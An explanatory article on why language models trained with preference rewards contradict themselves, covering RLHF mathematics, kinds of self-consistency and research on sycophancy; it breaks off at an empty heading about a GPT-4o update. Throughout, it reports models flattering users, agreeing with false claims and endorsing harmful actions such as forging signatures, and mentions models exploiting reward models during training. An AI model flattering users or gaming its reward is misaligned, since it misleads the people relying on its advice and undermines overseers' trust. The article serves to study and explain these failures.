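# Why language models trained on approval and fluency can contradict themselves, and whether training rewards can fix it

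## What is self-consistency in a language model, and how are such models trained?

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text, one word or part of a word at a time. It is self-consistent if its answers to related questions do not contradict each other. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with savings, and it says it would never advise putting money into shares if the user will need that money within a year, because shares can lose a third of their value in one bad quarter. Ten turns later, the user mentions that a friend has made money on chip makers' shares, and that the deposit for a flat, due in eight months, is sitting in the bank. The model replies that a spread of technology shares would be a sensible way to earn more on the deposit, which contradicts its earlier advice.

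A reader who saw only one of these replies might accept it, but the two can't both be right, because nothing about the user's situation changed between them. Developers build these models in stages, and knowing those stages helps explain how such contradictions could arise.

### The training stages

Training starts with predicting the next token, which may be a word or part of one. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. After this stage, the model has learned a lot about finance, for example, but from people who disagree about it. It also has no particular tendency to answer questions, because the text after a question on a web page may be an answer, another question or an advertisement.

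*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a raw model of this kind, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts. The developers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples, which means they continued training it to predict text, now using the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

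Next came preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. In preference training, raters read several answers to the same prompt and say which they like better, rather than writing answers themselves. In the InstructGPT project, they ranked four to nine answers at a time. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

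A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who worked on paired comparisons in the 1950s. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

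If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, raters should prefer A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point, and they set the average score of the human-written answers to 0. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that the raters made.

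Those choices are noisy. Two InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted other raters' choices about 70% of the time. The reward model learns something closer to the raters' majority preference than to a standard.

In the last step the language model itself trains against that score. The procedure draws a prompt at random, the model writes one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Left to run freely, this tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, so the developers subtract a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier self. The quantity that training pushes up is

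r(x, y) − β · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, q the probability under the model in training, p the probability under the version from before this step, and β a number that sets how much drift costs. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it used to be, the penalty is about 2.3 times β. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is what the logarithm comes to when averaged over the model's answers.) The recipe worked, at least by the raters' lights: they preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

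Developers have since added training on verifiable rewards, where a program instead of a rater checks whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. This suits mathematics and programming but is much less useful for advice about a deposit. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write preference training and training on verifiable rewards with the same formula, the expected value of a reward that depends on one prompt and one answer. They argue that such a reward leaves out how the answer relates to any other answer.

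### Four kinds of self-consistency

Researchers do not agree on what consistency means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that some researchers made up a definition to suit their own experiment, some used a very broad one, and some gave none. Four kinds of consistency are worth distinguishing, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

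The simplest form of self-consistency is giving the same answer when a question is reworded. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) tested this with phrases for the model to complete, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that fills in NBC for one and ABC for the other has contradicted itself. The paper covers only cases with a single right answer, because two different replies to "name a city in France" don't contradict each other. A rewording can also keep the question the same and change only what the user reveals about their own opinion. If the answer then moves towards that opinion when it should not, the failure is called sycophancy, which Pres and colleagues treat as a breach of this kind of consistency.

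A self-consistent model must also accept whatever follows logically from its answers. Novikova and colleagues list the usual tests. If a statement is true, its negation must be false. A symmetric relation must get the same verdict when its terms are swapped. If X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X must imply Z. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) adds two more types of consistency for multi-step reasoning. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of inconsistency, in which a model places point A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but then places C between A and B.

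Lin and colleagues also found a way to count such failures. In one test, they gave a model twenty dated items from the arts and asked which item in each pair came earlier. Each reply becomes an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the replies are consistent, the items can be put in an order where every arrow points forward. This is impossible if the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A. The score is the share of arrows that point backwards in the best order an approximate method can find, so it somewhat overstates the inconsistency. On the arts set, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored 3.7%, or 7 of the 190 arrows. A small model distilled from it, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64%. None of the twelve models tested was consistent across all the tasks. In a family-tree puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's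 grandmother. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the figures are better evidence of what the failure looks like than of how common it is now.

A model can also contradict its own output. When asked for a capital city on the Danube, it may answer Prague, but when asked whether Prague lies on the Danube, it may correctly answer no. This is the generator-evaluator gap, more often called the generator-validator gap in the literature. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from the obvious test, which is to let the model answer a question freely, ask it yes or no whether that answer is correct, and count how often it answers yes. The flaw in this test is that a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score.

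Later papers define consistency more strictly. *RankAlign* (2025) argues against checking only the answers that the model happened to produce, and requires production and judgement to agree over the whole range of candidates, including ones the model would rarely write. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the strictest definition. A model is consistent if, as a judge, it accepts exactly the answers that are valid by its own standards, and if, as a writer, it gives some probability to every one of those answers and none to any other. No real model will meet this definition exactly, but it does rule out a model that accepts every answer, unless that model also gives every answer some probability.

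The savings conversation concerns the remaining kind of self-consistency, whether a model follows the rules it states. Pres and colleagues place this in a wider class, in which one of the model's answers describes how it behaves on other questions or requests. For example, a model might claim that it would refuse one request but not another, or that it gets about 70% of mathematics questions right. To test such a claim, researchers first get the description from the model and then give it the cases the description covers.

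The second step can require judgment, because rules in ordinary language have unspoken exceptions. If a model states that it does not give out drug doses and then repeats the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol, two sensible people could disagree about whether it broke its rule. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing the model's responses across cases instead of asking it for a rule. Novikova and colleagues describe work on "moral consistency", which is whether a model's values stay free of contradiction from one situation to the next, and on "norm inconsistency", where a model applies different norms to similar situations.

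### Consistent is not the same as correct

A model can be consistent without its answers being true. For example, a model that completes both Seinfeld phrases with CBS is consistent but wrong both times. Lin and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an imaginary model whose world has no contradictions but places every country at the North Pole, each with an area of one square metre.

If two factual answers contradict each other, at least one is false, and nobody needs an answer key to know it. Someone who has never heard of Seinfeld can still tell that it did not premiere on both NBC and ABC. This is a large part of why self-consistency interests researchers, since verified answers are scarce, while a model's own answers are easy to generate. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer to drop. In the savings case, the rule was sound and the later advice was bad. It could as easily have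 been a silly rule followed by a sensible exception, and then sticking to the rule would have served the user worse. Variety is also not always a fault, since, as Novikova and colleagues point out, someone brainstorming may want answers that differ.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used "self-consistency" in a different sense in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, as the name of a method for getting better answers from a model that has already been trained. The method asks the model the same question many times, lets it reason its way to an answer each time, and keeps the most common answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, and explains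 why choosing the most common answer can help even a model that is usually wrong. If 30% of the samples reach the right answer and the other 70% are spread over many different mistakes, the right answer is still the most common.

Majority voting is useful, but it is different from the property of self-consistency. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and it compares repeated answers to one question, not answers to different questions. A model using it could settle on one answer for the first Seinfeld phrase and a different answer for the second.

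### One conversation or two

The user in the savings example got both replies in one continuous conversation, or session, so the model's input for the second reply included the first. Many experiments instead put the two questions in separate queries, so the input for each contains nothing from the other. If x₁ and y₁ are the first question and answer and x₂ is the second question, the model draws its second answer y₂ from p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) in a session and from p(y₂ | x₂) in a separate query.

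When a model answers separate queries, any agreement between the answers has to come from what it learned in training. Pres and colleagues define their objective for this case, sampling each answer from its own prompt. Within a session, the model can also agree with itself by copying what it wrote earlier. A contradiction there may mean that the model failed to use its earlier text, that something the user wrote in between changed its answer, or that it corrected a mistake, which most users would welcome. A good score on separate queries is therefore weak evidence of consistency within a session, and vice versa. The yes-or-no test for the generator-evaluator gap falls between the two, because the second prompt quotes the first answer but need not include the conversation that led to it.

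Chance can also make a model's answers to separate queries differ. Models usually pick each word partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much, so even the same question can get two different answers. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate the measured inconsistency by making the model produce words it normally wouldn't. A careful experiment with reworded questions therefore needs a baseline for how often the model's answers conflict when the wording stays the same.

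## Why can a reward for single answers miss a contradiction?

A contradiction takes at least two statements, but the usual training methods score one answer at a time. Pres and colleagues think that sycophancy, gaps in logical reasoning and confident wrong answers share a cause, which is that developers specify and check a model's behaviour one prompt at a time. Developers usually treat these as separate faults and try to fix them with better data or better prompts.

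### What training adds up

Preference training and training on verifiable rewards both look for the parameters that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ E[ r(x, y) ], with x taken from D and y drawn from q(y | x)

As before, x is a prompt, y an answer, q(y | x) the answer's probability under the model in training, and r the score. D is the set of training prompts. E is the average score over the model's possible answers, weighted by their probability, and Σ adds up these averages over all the prompts. The KL penalty is subtracted from each term separately and, like the score, involves only one prompt at a time.

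Fine-tuning on written examples uses a simpler sum, Σ log q(y | x), over pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y. The sum grows as the model gives the example answers more probability. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to accept that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, a false claim that Pres and colleagues made up as an example. The model should then also reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. But the sum includes a term for that second statement only if somebody writes a training example about it.

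No term in either sum contains two answers to two different prompts. If the answers conflict, nothing is subtracted.

### Two questions about a promise

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to break a promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The reward model gives "no" a score of 0.9 and "sometimes" a score of 0.7. In a separate query, another user says they have just broken a promise to a friend for convenience and asks what the chatbot thinks. The reward model gives "you were right" a score of 0.8 and "you were wrong" a score of 0.5, which is plausible because raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user. There are four possible pairs of answers.

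| General question | The user's own case | Total score | Do the answers fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | You were right | 1.7 | No |
| Sometimes | You were right | 1.5 | Yes |
| No | You were wrong | 1.4 | Yes |
| Sometimes | You were wrong | 1.2 | Yes |

The only contradictory pair gets the highest total. The reward scores each answer separately, so the highest-scoring pair combines the highest-scoring answer to each question. Directly preventing the contradiction would require a reward that scores the two answers together.

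The KL penalty stops the model from always giving the highest-reward answer. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model was initially equally likely to give either answer to each question, then after training it gives the answer "no" to the general question about 88% of the time and "you were right" to the second user about 95% of the time. Because it draws the two answers independently, they contradict each other about 84% of the time.

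This calculation assumes that training can set each answer without affecting the other. In a real model, both answers come from the same parameters, so training the model to say "no" to the general question might also make "you were wrong" more likely. Pres and colleagues concede that consistency can emerge from scoring single answers. They say this mainly requires regularities in the process that produces the data, a model flexible enough to capture them, and training data that covers enough cases.

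Pres and colleagues reply that developers have nearly exhausted the text they can easily obtain to extend coverage, yet sycophancy and factual inconsistency are still common. This is a weaker claim than the one about the sum, because they mention that leading laboratories are turning to synthetic data, which could cover more cases. The faults might also persist because the reward gives them high scores, such as the 0.8 for "you were right". In that case, more prompts scored the same way would make the faults worse.

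### What if every score were right?

Suppose breaking a promise for convenience is wrong, and the reward model gets this right in both cases. It would then give 0.8 to "you were wrong" and 0.5 to "you were right". The best total is still 1.7, but it now belongs to a consistent pair. This happens without comparing the two answers, because true statements can't contradict each other. Similarly, a program that correctly checks answers to 17 × 23 and 391 ÷ 23 will reward answers that agree, even though it checks each one separately.

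So the structural argument applies only where the reward is wrong or doesn't favor either answer. Reward models are sometimes wrong. InstructGPT's, for example, sometimes mispredicted which answers new raters would choose. But errors don't always produce contradictions. A reward model that wrongly prefers both "sometimes" and "you were right" will train a chatbot that is lax but consistent. To produce a contradiction, the reward model has to make different errors on related prompts, and researchers can test whether it does.

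A reward for single answers can miss a contradiction because no training prompt covers the case, or because several answers are acceptable and the reward scores them equally. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether it writes dates with the day first or the month first, and separately ask it to write a letter, which it could date "3 April" or "April 3". Either answer to each request is fine. If the chatbot says it puts the day first and then writes "April 3", it has broken its stated rule, but both answers deserve full marks. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because neither answer is wrong on its own. The structural argument is hard to rebut in such cases, although they often matter less than cases where one of the answers is false.

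### When both answers are in one conversation

The argument also assumes that the two questions are asked in separate sessions. Within a session, the second prompt includes the first exchange, so the score becomes r((x₁, y₁, x₂), y₂). A rater who can see that the chatbot said "no" a few lines earlier can mark it down for then saying "you were right". A single-answer reward could catch this contradiction if raters check the earlier answer and the reward model learns to penalize the contradiction as they do.

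The usual training data gives a reward model little practice at spotting replies that contradict earlier ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. They attribute this to the time raters need, since comparing two long conversations takes much longer than comparing two short answers. A pair that differs only in the last reply could still teach the model to penalize contradictions, if the losing reply contradicted something earlier and the rater rejected it for that reason. How much these pairs help depends on how often that happens, which can't be determined from the format of the data alone.

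Li and colleagues tried to fill the gap with artificial conversations. They took the opening of a real conversation and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to generate two continuations, including both the user's and the assistant's turns. In one version, a hidden change to the instruction at each turn made the assistant's reply worse, for example by making it inconsistent with earlier turns. They added about 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the mixture. They tested the reward model by using it to select the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations above those selected by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. This suggests that the ordinary data had left something out, but the same model both wrote the extra pairs and judged the results, and it judged overall quality rather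 than counting contradictions.

Other evidence shows that earlier turns affect the score, without showing why. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, removed everything before the user's last message and scored the final reply again. Scores changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations for all seventeen models they scored this way, so none of these models bases its score only on the last message and reply. This doesn't show that any of them detects contradictions, because any reply to a message such as "and the other one?" would look odd without the earlier turns. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that a benchmark of multi-turn conversations was harder for reward models than one of general helpfulness. None of these experiments measured how often human raters look back for contradictions.

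Even a reward model that considered earlier answers would affect only the later answer under the usual procedure, because, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains, the earlier turns come from a dataset. The chatbot receives its reward of 0.9 for answering "no" to the general question about promises before anyone asks the second question, so it isn't penalized for stating a principle that it later abandons.

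Training can instead let the model continue its own conversations and reward it with the average score of all its replies. Suppose the reward model lowers the score of "you were right" from 0.8 to 0.3 when it follows "no". The contradictory pair now averages 0.6, while "no" followed by "you were wrong" averages 0.7. But if the reward model doesn't lower the score, the contradictory pair averages 0.85 and still earns the higher reward. In the 2026 experiments, this kind of training did not by itself stop the model from exploiting the reward model. The model learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as piling several questions into one reply.

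### Reward models that mismatch questions and answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether reward models make different errors on related prompts, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs questions that look alike but have different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. It checks whether a reward model scores "random access memory" higher than "read-only memory" as an answer to the RAM question. It also checks whether the model scores "random access memory" higher after the RAM question than after the ROM question. Guessing would get 50% on both checks.

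Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a language model released in 2023, on data for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. The reward models averaged 53.6% on the first check and 49.4% on the second, close to what random guessing would achieve. The human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, but they came from three of the paper's authors voting on 100 examples. On ordinary test data, where both answers respond to the same question, the reward models picked the preferred answer 75.6% of the time. They had probably learned much more about what a better answer looks like than about which question it answers.

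The result on the second check is less surprising than it looks, because the check compares scores across prompts, while the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences within a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain that one could add 5 to every score for the RAM question and subtract 3 from every score for the ROM question without changing how well the reward model fits the raters' choices. The training therefore guarantees nothing about how the two questions' scores compare. This doesn't explain the result on the first check, which compares two answers to one question.

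Shen and colleagues then tested whether this affects the chatbot by training one with the ordinary reward model and another with a reward model given extra training on contrasting pairs. On 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, raters preferred the chatbot with the improved reward model 42.2% of the time and the other 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The usefulness rating rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but factuality rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for conversations. So a reward model that better matches answers to questions seems to produce a more useful chatbot, but none of these tests measured how often the chatbot contradicted itself.

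These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because newer reward models do much better on a related test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer after its own prompt and after four random prompts from the same dataset. They tested five reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. The weakest scored 88% of answers highest after their own prompt, and the best 99%, compared with 20% for guessing. But a random prompt is much easier to rule out than a question about ROM. When the wrong prompts came from related tasks, the gap between scores after right and wrong prompts shrank for four of the five models. For example, ArmoRM's gap fell from 3.65 standard deviations to 1.90.

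Three of those five reward models learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Their training objective didn't require the right prompt to score higher than a wrong one, but they learned to score it higher anyway. Likewise, Pres and colleagues show that the training sum doesn't penalise contradictions, but a model can still learn habits that the sum doesn't require.

Reward models for mathematics can notice when a solution doesn't match its question, but they can often pick a correct solution without seeing the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. (By "consistency" they mean that a solution is internally coherent and fits its question, not that a model's answers to different questions agree.) In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 16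 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four sets of problems, its picks were right 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% with the question deleted. A worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the question, so the small difference is weaker evidence against the reward models than it may seem. Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, affected the scores more than deleting it did.

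Rewording is a more direct test of uneven errors, because the right answer stays the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and answers in a standard benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. Leading reward models still lost accuracy throughout, and sometimes did worse than chance. In one case, swapping the formats of right and wrong mathematical answers cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. If a reward model's preferences change with the wording, it could reward "no" for one phrasing of the question about promises and "sometimes" for another, and a language model trained on both phrasings would learn to contradict itself.

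Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the harder chat questions, changes in wording and format lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and the new one's by 8.7. However, the new model was less accurate on the original wording, at 66.4% compared with 70.6%. Language models trained with the new reward model produced better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons. The reward model still scored one answer at a time during that training, because the wordings had been compared earlier, when the reward model itself was trained.

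## Why does preference training favour agreeing with the user?

The contradiction about broken promises came from made-up scores that were higher for "you were right" than for "you were wrong". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when raters' choices will produce scores like these, and when training on those scores will make a model agree more often with false claims. The evidence on whether raters really choose this way is mixed.

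### From raters' choices to a reward gap

One of their example prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes but isn't sure. Muscle can't turn into fat, so an answer can either agree with the user or correct them. The reward model can learn whether raters value agreement above correction only from a mixed pair, with one answer of each sort.

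Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in reward into a probability, so running it backwards gives the difference in reward:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

This simplified case assumes that all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another. Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues take the same logarithm for each mixed pair and average the results. They prove that the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when this average logarithm is above zero. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. If the fit is only approximate, the average logarithm must exceed a margin of error to guarantee that agreement gets the higher average reward.

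Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Raters still pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02, so the reward very slightly favours correction. A survey showing that raters usually favour agreement would therefore not quite settle which of the two the reward favours.

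### How training widens the gap

The factor exp(r/β) from the promise example applies here too, but Shapira and colleagues replace 1/β with an optimisation strength, s, which measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If a model agreed with the user in a share p of its answers before this training, and g is the reward gap, then afterwards it agrees in a share

p · exp(s·g) / (p · exp(s·g) + 1 − p)

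If a model originally agreed 30% of the time and the gap is 0.41, then at strength 1 the factor exp(s·g) is 1.5, and the model now agrees 0.45/1.15 of the time, or about 39%. At strength 5 the factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the model agrees about 76% of the time. Raters chose the agreeing answer in only 60% of mixed pairs, so at strength 5 the model favours agreement more than they did.

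The effect also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 7% of the time at strength 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect is nearly absent when a model is confident in its own knowledge and largest when it was already uncertain.

Without the simplifying assumption, training increases agreement when the average of exp(s·r) is higher over the agreeing answers than over the correcting ones. When s is small, this comes down to comparing average rewards. When s is large, a few very high scores can dominate, so the gap in average reward is a less reliable guide. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and at s = 0.1 the model's agreement rises from 30% to 31%. At s = 1 it falls to 7%, because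 training strongly favours the rare high-scoring corrections. Rare, very persuasive agreeing answers could have the opposite effect.

### Do real reward models have this gap?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the test set in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Shapira and colleagues then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

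Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the share was similar for all the reward models, regardless of size. On most prompts, answers that corrected the user scored higher. Some of the gap may come from style, because a model instructed to support the user may also write in a more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether agreeing answers had scored higher, had a different model write N answers to each prompt, and kept the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, applies pressure towards high rewards without changing the model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. The model and selection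 procedure were the same for both groups, so this is fairly good evidence that the reward determined the direction of the change. They also compared a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a single pair of models.

### Charging the model for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

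λ = (1/s) · ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(s·r) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. In the simplified case, λ equals the reward gap, 0.41, at any strength, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before preference training. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below that rate, but it disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. The researchers prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

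The paper that proposes the smallest sufficient penalty does not train a model with it. It cites earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N sampling and got less sycophantic answers. Whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the model's usefulness than a cruder one is still untested.

Using the penalty requires a way to detect agreement, which is often implicit, for example in which facts an answer leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only where the user is wrong, so developers need to know which beliefs are false. If they could label false beliefs reliably, they would already have much of what they need for a verifiable reward.

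### What raters choose

The mathematics assumes a bias in raters' choices without showing that it exists. Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the rater's choice from a weighted sum of the features. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

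No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank depended on the analysis setup. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Training can turn even a 6-point effect into a larger change in behaviour. If matching the user's views raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the reward gap would be ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 59% of the time at strength 5.

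Their optimisation experiments gave more mixed results than that calculation. When they used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to select answers or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because agreement was only one of the things the reward model favoured. Best-of-N sampling gave more truthful answers when the reward model's input included a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

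Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate how far each answer went along with it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They studied three datasets: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues drew on; Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote between answers from different models; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

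| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many tied pairs, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So 60% is realistic for two of the datasets, but only when valid and invalid claims are combined. The theory is about false claims, and the datasets differ on those. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that went along with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

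They also suggest that preference training could favour agreement without any rater making a mistake. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly prefer agreement most of the time, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It could then favour agreement with false claims even if the raters never did. The theory of Shapira and colleagues doesn't capture this effect because it lets the reward model fit each prompt perfectly without carrying anything over from other prompts, whereas a real reward model has to generalise.

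Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters sometimes favour answers that agree with a false claim. A supportive answer may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person already holds the mistaken belief.

Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions around values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, then trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on an AI judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, models whose instructions emphasised such a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose instructions played it down. The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random could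 raise or lower the rate, so the experiment shows that grading instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not that typical ones do.

### People asking about their own conflicts

Users asking about their own quarrels have more at stake than hired raters do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in another set, which included lying and forging a signature.

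The models varied widely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives figures of 18% for Gemini and 79% for Qwen, read from the paper's chart of the Reddit posts. The choice of posts also makes humans look good, because a model could differ from the human verdict only by being more lenient.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, almost certainly means 49 percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues don't say so. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the figure covers the Reddit posts and a set of general requests for advice. On the Reddit posts the human rate was 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On the general requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. A relative increase of about half would put the models near 58%, but the paper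 labels each model's bar with its difference from the 39%, and The Decoder gives these differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. If the headline figure is in percentage points, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the general requests.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the endorsing model 6–9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and in comparisons between models were 13% more willing to use it again.

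Participants who received endorsement were more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined cases, and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

If a developer used those quality ratings as a reward, training would favour the endorsing replies. But the study doesn't quite match preference training, because each participant saw only one sort of reply and never chose between the two. It also compared endorsement only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply. A rater who had no stake in the quarrel and compared the replies side by side might well choose differently.

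### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

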